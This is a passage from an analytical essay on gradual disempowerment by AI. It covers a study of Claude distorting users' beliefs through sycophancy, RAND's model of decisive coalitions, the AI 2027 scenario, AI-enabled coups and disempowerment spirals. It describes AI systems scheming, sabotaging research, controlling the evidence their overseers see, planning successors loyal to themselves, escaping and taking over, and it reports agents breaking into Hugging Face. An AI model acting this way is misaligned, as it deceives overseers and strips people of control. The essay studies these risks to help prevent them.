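Employment figures also leave out the labour share of income, which could fall a long way even if everyone kept their job. If total wages made up 60% of GDP and grew by 3% a year while the economy grew by 5%, they would make up just under 50% after ten years. A steady fall in the labour share would mean the economy depended less on workers' spending, though it wouldn't show that AI was responsible. Hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November 2026, the smallest increase in almost six years, but that isn't enough to work out the labour share,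 which also depends on output and hours worked.

### Delegated decisions

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by four researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for harmful delegation in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers also helped develop the argument for gradual disempowerment.

Some researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. For example, an AI might convince someone who cares about a local forest that it is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic growth first, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

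The researchers couldn't observe users' values directly, so they mostly measured the potential for such distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard, because it would still be met if the model rated a conversation severe and a person rated it moderate.

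Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, usually because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and then regretted it. These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. The rates are also probably underestimates, since people may never realise that they have a false belief, or may not return to tell Claude about their regret.

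The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

Disempowerment potential also seems to have become more common. The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found a marked rise from about June 2025. The rise occurred even within the riskiest subjects, so a change of subject can't fully explain it. But different people may have begun to leave ratings. Complaints about simple mistakes may also have become rarer as Claude made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential higher than average, so a company that trained its AI to earn good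 ratings might encourage the problem.

*Who's in Charge?* measures harmful delegation in people's private use of one company's AI, not how much people delegate. A manager who lets AI set every price and is happy with the results wouldn't count as disempowered, and neither would someone who lost a skill they didn't need in order to live by their values. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether anyone was making fewer decisions over time.

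Gradual disempowerment depends more on what companies and governments delegate to AI, and the figures on this are much cruder. Lichtenberg cites a Census Bureau survey in which 25% of American workplaces reported using AI. In that figure, a firm that uses AI to tidy its emails counts the same as one that lets AI choose whom to hire.

### Lost influence

There is no widely accepted way to track how much influence people are losing to AI. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), proposes one based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is "decisive" if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is "minimal" if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions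 are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether they consist of people or AI.

In one model, people can lose influence when an institution removes them from a decision, gives AI systems a say in it, or lets AI choose which options people see.

A five-member committee that decides by majority vote shows how the first two work together. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the members one at a time.

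| People | AI systems | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing one member leaves people with 80% of the votes but removes six of the ten ways they could decide without AI. After the third replacement, the AI systems have a majority and people can no longer decide anything by themselves. However, the table shows only who could decide. If every AI voted as the person it replaced would have, the committee's decisions wouldn't change.

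AI could also control the committee's agenda without being a member. If an AI selects three of 200 job applicants for a five-person committee to interview, people still cast every vote, but the other 197 have no chance. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out.

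In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consisted of a few people, the result would be power concentration, but if AI systems controlled it, people might be unable to regain power. They might have lost the necessary skills, or the AI might resist. Boudreaux also mentions the cost and difficulty of removing AI from many institutions at once.

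Real institutions, such as government departments, are harder to analyse than a committee because they have no fixed list of voters. Someone has to judge, for example, whether an AI that drafts a minister's briefings counts as a member of the coalition. Boudreaux therefore also suggests simpler indicators, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. How these indicators change over time matters more than their current levels.

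If people override an AI less often over time, the AI may have improved, or people may have become worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and people catch 80% of its mistakes, so they override it in 8% of cases. If the AI improves until it is wrong in only 2% of cases, and people still catch 80% of its mistakes, the override rate falls to 1.6%. It would also fall to 1.6% if the AI didn't improve but people came to trust it so much that they caught only 16% of its mistakes. Uncorrected mistakes would make up 0.4% of decisions in the first case and 8.4% in the second. An organisation could find out which was happening by planting some errors and seeing how many its staff caught.

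Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider requiring a minimum level of human participation in areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check whether they could return decisions to people. In June 2026 RAND was still developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

### Disempowerment or ordinary automation

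In past waves of automation, people lost some kinds of work and moved into others, and real wages rose. Gradual disempowerment could look much the same at first, with low unemployment, fewer openings in some occupations and more reliance on AI.

| What to measure | Ordinary automation | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Young people who can't get exposed jobs | Most find other work as new kinds of job appear | Fewer find work, because AI does the new jobs too |
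| Experienced workers | Stay in demand | Lose work as AI learns what they know |
| Labour share of income | Falls for a while, then levels off | Keeps falling |
| Planted errors that people catch | About as many as before | Fewer each year |
| Work that people could take back from AI | Most essential services | Less and less |
| Public policy | Still changes when voters want it to | Responds less to voters |

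The ADP data partly show whether other work has made up for the decline in exposed occupations. In November 2022, those occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25. By June 2026, their decline had reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%, but growth in other occupations had offset about two-thirds of that, leaving total employment about 2% lower. Employment in every older group had grown. These figures can be used to support either an expectation of ordinary automation, because other jobs grew, or a worry about disempowerment, because that growth did not cover the whole loss. A general slowdown in hiring could also explain part of the shortfall, since young people depend most on new openings.

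These data barely help to distinguish gradual disempowerment from ordinary automation. If the observed pattern had a 60% chance of appearing early in the first and a 50% chance early in the second, someone who began with even odds should now put the chance of gradual disempowerment at about 55%. The data are much stronger evidence against the claim that AI has already displaced a large share of workers. They are weaker evidence about the near future, because AI's capabilities have grown faster than its use, and the payroll records end before companies released the strongest models of 2026.

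It could take a decade to learn whether enough new jobs appear for people. If they don't, workers will have lost much of the leverage they get from being needed by then. Deliberately planting errors could reveal a loss of control much sooner, but only in the organisations that try it.

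## Scenarios that combine displacement with rapid capability growth

AI has displaced few workers so far, but companies and governments might hand over work to it much faster if its abilities grew much faster. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which misaligned AI gains control of the world this way. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a few people could use AI to take over a country. In both cases, AI becomes very capable and replaces people in important jobs.

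### The two processes in *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI that can do AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure its progress by how many times faster its algorithms improve than they would without help from AI.

| Date in the story | What AI can do | What people have handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Speeds up algorithmic progress 1.5 times | Routine parts of coding and office work |
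| January 2027 | Speeds it up 3 times | Much of the engineering, with each researcher managing a team of AI systems |
| March 2027 | Speeds it up 4 times | Nearly all coding |
| September 2027 | Speeds it up about 50 times | Most AI research and the company's cybersecurity |
| December 2027 | Far exceeds the best human AI researchers | Much of the company's strategy, and advice to senior officials |
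| 2028 | Far exceeds people in every field | Economic management, weapons design and robot factories |

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. But training rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and seeming honest, so it cares about research results and treats its developers' rules as a nuisance. It secretly plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4 instead of people.

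Researchers find signs of sabotage, and in October someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. With a Chinese project only two months behind, a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 then controls what evidence the committee sees, wins more autonomy, and becomes a trusted adviser to political and military leaders.

By December Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off if they tried. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments, each afraid of the other, let AI run new industrial zones that soon produce a million robots a month. The two countries' AI systems then negotiate a peace deal that secretly serves their own aims. In 2030 the AI that results from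 the deal kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Rapid growth produces an AI that can outwit its supervisors and gives OpenBrain a reason not to stop. At 50 times the old rate, OpenBrain makes more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, so a two-month lead looks very hard to give up. At 1.5 times the old rate, the same lead would amount to only three months of progress. Handing work over to the AI gives it access and trust, and later the factories and robots that let it survive without people.

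Mass unemployment plays almost no part in the loss of control in this scenario. By October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new jobs, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. People lose control two months later because of what one company and a few officials have delegated to AI. Most other workers become obsolete only after the point of no return, so employment figures would give little warning of a catastrophe like this one.

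The story doesn't need a sudden jump in capability either, because research speeds up over many months. The public might still experience a jump, because OpenBrain keeps its best models secret for the first half of 2027 and then releases one far better than anything people outside the company have used.

### Removing each process from *AI 2027*

Without the acceleration, people would have much longer to respond. At 1.5 times the ordinary rate of progress, OpenBrain would need more than five years to advance as far as it does in the two months after Agent-4 arrives. In that time, researchers could investigate the signs of sabotage, and voters could replace the officials who ignored those signs. People might still fail, as they do in Christiano's slower stories, but a single committee vote would be much less likely to decide the outcome.

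Suppose instead that Agent-4 is just as capable, but OpenBrain doesn't let it run cybersecurity, design its successor or advise anyone. It would then have to escape or find some other way to gain power. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in an interview for AXRP's *50* (2026) that escaping is unattractive because the leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would probably fall behind the systems still at the company. People might also notice the escape and unite against it. An AI that stays can influence the company and then the government.

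Lifland allows for exceptions. An AI might run away if it had no chance of controlling its successor. It might also release a biological weapon and offer the vaccine only to countries that agreed to help it. Keeping AI out of important jobs would therefore make a takeover harder but would not rule it out.

*AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers stop the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a model whose reasoning people can read, although at first it makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Its successors are aligned. Capability still grows very fast and people still hand over most of their work, but humanity survives, and the committee is in a position to shape the future. Rapid capability growth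 and displacement together therefore don't produce an AI takeover unless the AI is misaligned, though they can still concentrate power among very few people.

Lifland says the team also tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than a few months. They couldn't find a realistic way for governments to allow that much time.

### Later forecasts and criticism

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2027 when he began writing *AI 2027* and 2028 when it came out, and he later pushed it to about 2030. He and his colleagues then began to expect faster progress again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

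In August the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that AI was progressing about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The Chinese government had not merged its AI projects, though it does in the story. A survey showed no rise in public concern about AI. The team also lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, because developers need time to train new models before they can benefit from better algorithms.

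METR's estimates for Anthropic changed the forecasts again, since they imply that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is five months ahead of the story, and all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such AI would do better with no human researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

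This revision depends heavily on a rough estimate for one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI might take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. The very rapid progress Christiano expects is compatible with the continuous growth he has long predicted.

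How a takeoff interacts with displacement depends more on how long it lasts than on when it begins. In AI 2027, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about nine months. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives a median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence, and about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. A ten-year transition would leave time for several elections and for much of the slow displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

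The best-known criticism of *AI 2027*, by the blogger titotal, concerns the model used to forecast its dates. Lifland accepted some of titotal's points and changed the model, but disagreed that such forecasts have little value. The argument doesn't depend on the dates, since the same events could happen in 2035.

The scenario depends on the claim that AI will be misaligned, which has less support. Lifland says this claim mostly reflects what the team already believed, and he is unsure how likely alignment is to go well. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why people in the story find alignment so hard while Agent-4 succeeds almost immediately. Lifland answered that Agent-4 puts perhaps a thousand times as much effort into it, and that copying existing goals may be easier than instilling new ones. That is plausible, but if Agent-4 failed, it would face the same danger from its successor as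 people do.

The story also assumes that one company is well ahead, but Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. A misaligned AI might then have to compete for influence with other AI systems that could expose it, although the government might still come to rely on a single company. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources, but the survivors would still be permanently disempowered.

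### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario that doesn't require the AI to have aims of its own. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do their jobs and obeys only the person seizing power, that person no longer needs their cooperation.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 99% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or warns the public is about 0.004%. If machines replace all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90%. Real soldiers influence one another and often join the side they expect to win, so coups can succeed even though they need many people. But the example illustrates how much protection a government gets when a coup requires many people's cooperation.

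Davidson and colleagues consider AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are most likely to use it for a coup, even in established democracies. A leader could openly replace staff with loyal AI. An AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, such as military robots that pass security tests. Or a few officials could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to increase their power until they can stage a coup.

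Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, distinguishes three routes to seizing power. Plotters could take over an existing army, build an automated force of their own, or win an election and use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The table shows what happens to each route if people keep their jobs, or if nobody has better AI than anyone else.

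| Route | If people still staff the army and government | If rivals have equally capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over an army | Plotters again need soldiers to join them | Still possible if the army's machines obey one person |
| Building a private force | Possible only if it can defeat a human army | Much harder, because others can build forces too |
| Dismantling checks from office | Officials and judges can refuse or warn the public | Still possible, though opponents can use AI to resist |

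A president who already commands the army gains most from replacing soldiers and officials with AI. The replacement could take decades, and the president would not need better AI than other countries or companies have. A company starts without an army, so it needs a large lead in AI capability to build one before anyone stops it. Fast growth could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, but the company would still have to build or capture weapons and factories.

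Neither displacement nor a lead in capability is enough to seize power if the machines refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check AI for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several organisations. They also want governments to buy critical systems from independent suppliers. If four suppliers provide equal shares of an army's robots, someone who corrupts one supplier controls only a quarter of them. This could still be dangerous, but the other robots could fight back.

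Owners of capital could also concentrate power without a coup, but a coup would give the winners direct control of force, which makes it easier to see how they could keep power permanently.

A successful coup could also lead to an AI takeover. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to control it. The plotters would already have removed many of the people who could have stopped the AI if it was secretly misaligned.

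### How displacement and growth reinforce each other

Displacement lowers the capability an AI needs to take over. In the earlier example, a company's AI gains 10 points a year, and the eighth AI is the first to cross the line at 75, beyond which people can't defeat it. If people also hand over more power stations, computer networks and weapons each year, and this lowers the line by 5 points a year, the line is at 50 in the sixth year. The AI scores 60 that year, so it could win two years sooner.

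The line could fall to the level of an AI that has stopped improving. If the company stopped after the fifth AI, which scores 50, and people kept handing over control, the line would fall to 50 a year later. A pause in AI development therefore protects people only if they also limit how much they depend on existing AI.

Rapid capability growth shortens the time people have to respond. In *AI 2027*, the point of no return comes only about two months after the leaked memo. OpenAI took about that long in 2026 to improve its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and another model still found a way onto the internet. Laws, court cases and elections usually take much longer. Rapid growth also speeds up displacement, because the more AI outperforms people, the greater the disadvantage of keeping people in their roles. In *AI 2027*, officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals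 who use it.

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, describe the general pattern of a disempowerment spiral, in which a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and weaken them further. A criminal gang, for example, might take over a city by frightening witnesses and bribing the police until nobody can stop it. This explains why people might fail to stop a threat even after it got bad.

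Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt divide the ability to respond into reasoning, coordination and implementation. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 weakens all three by misleading the committee about its aims, encouraging the arms race between America and China, and finally controlling the robots and weapons that people would need to resist it.

In a toy model, people can be bound to lose even when they start out five times as strong as the threat. They begin with a response capacity of 100. Each month, the threat grows by half, people reduce it by an amount equal to a tenth of their capacity, and it destroys capacity equal to a fifth of its size. A threat that starts at 15 disappears within four months. One that starts at 20 grows only to about 23 in that time, but by the ninth month it is larger than people's remaining capacity.

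If the threat doubled each month instead of growing by half, people would lose even if it started at 15. Rapid growth therefore makes it more important to act while a threat is small. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no tight argument that most existential risks work this way, and that an extremely fast takeoff might be an exception. An AI that could overpower everyone overnight wouldn't need to weaken them first.

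### When unreliable AI prevents takeover but not displacement

AI can rapidly become more capable without becoming more reliable. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) argues that unreliable AI makes takeover unlikely but makes slower harm more likely. An AI that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 41% chance of succeeding all four times. On a test of real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt, but right on all five of five attempts only 29% of the time.

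A takeover could require an AI to deceive people for months without a serious mistake. If each of a plan's 200 steps has a 99% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has a 13% chance of going unnoticed. Companies also limit what unreliable AI can do. Skorburg cites a study of AI agents in use, in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Companies can make AI more reliable by changing the work to suit it. Waymo first tested its self-driving taxis in suburbs with simple roads and sunny weather. Employers could similarly rebuild jobs and procedures around what AI does well, until it became very hard to give the work back to people. Skorburg thinks the most plausible existential risks come from such handovers, and considers extinction very unlikely.

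The argument that an AI's mistakes would protect people from a takeover is strongest for plans that one visible mistake would ruin. It is weaker for hacking, where an AI may be able to try many times and need only one success. Mistakes also protect people only if someone acts on them. For example, OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4, but the committee keeps using it. Skorburg also expects AI to become more reliable eventually. If people had rebuilt their workplaces and governments around it by then, the years of unreliability would have delayed a takeover but made a later one easier.

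### Adding and multiplying the probabilities

A fast takeover could also prevent gradual disempowerment by happening first. Suppose an abrupt takeover has a 10% chance, and a gradual loss of control has a 10% chance if no abrupt takeover occurs. The total risk is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%.

Proof that an abrupt takeover was impossible would lower the risk to 10%, because the gradual route would remain.

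A scenario that needs both a jump in capability and enough prior displacement can't be more likely than the two happening together, and it is less likely if people sometimes avoid catastrophe even then. If the jump has a 30% chance, the displacement has a 50% chance, and the two are independent, there is a 15% chance that both happen. If they lead to catastrophe in 60% of those cases, the risk from this scenario is 9%.

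Displacement and a jump in capability may not be independent, since handing research to AI could cause the jump. If every jump followed enough displacement, the upper limit on the probability of both would be 30%. *AI 2027* also requires only rapid growth, which is more likely than a jump. If rapid growth had a 60% chance and was independent of displacement, the limit for such a scenario would again be 30%.

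In practice, each process could be dangerous alone and more dangerous when combined with the other. The next table uses invented risks and keeps the chances of a jump and of prior displacement at 30% and 50%.

| What happens | Chance | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump after displacement | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| A jump without displacement | 15% | 15% | 2.3% |
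| Displacement without a jump | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 35% | 2% | 0.7% |

The total risk is about 12%. Preventing only the jump in capability or only the displacement would reduce it to about 6%, because either measure eliminates the combination of the two, which is the most dangerous case. Preventing both would reduce it to 2%.
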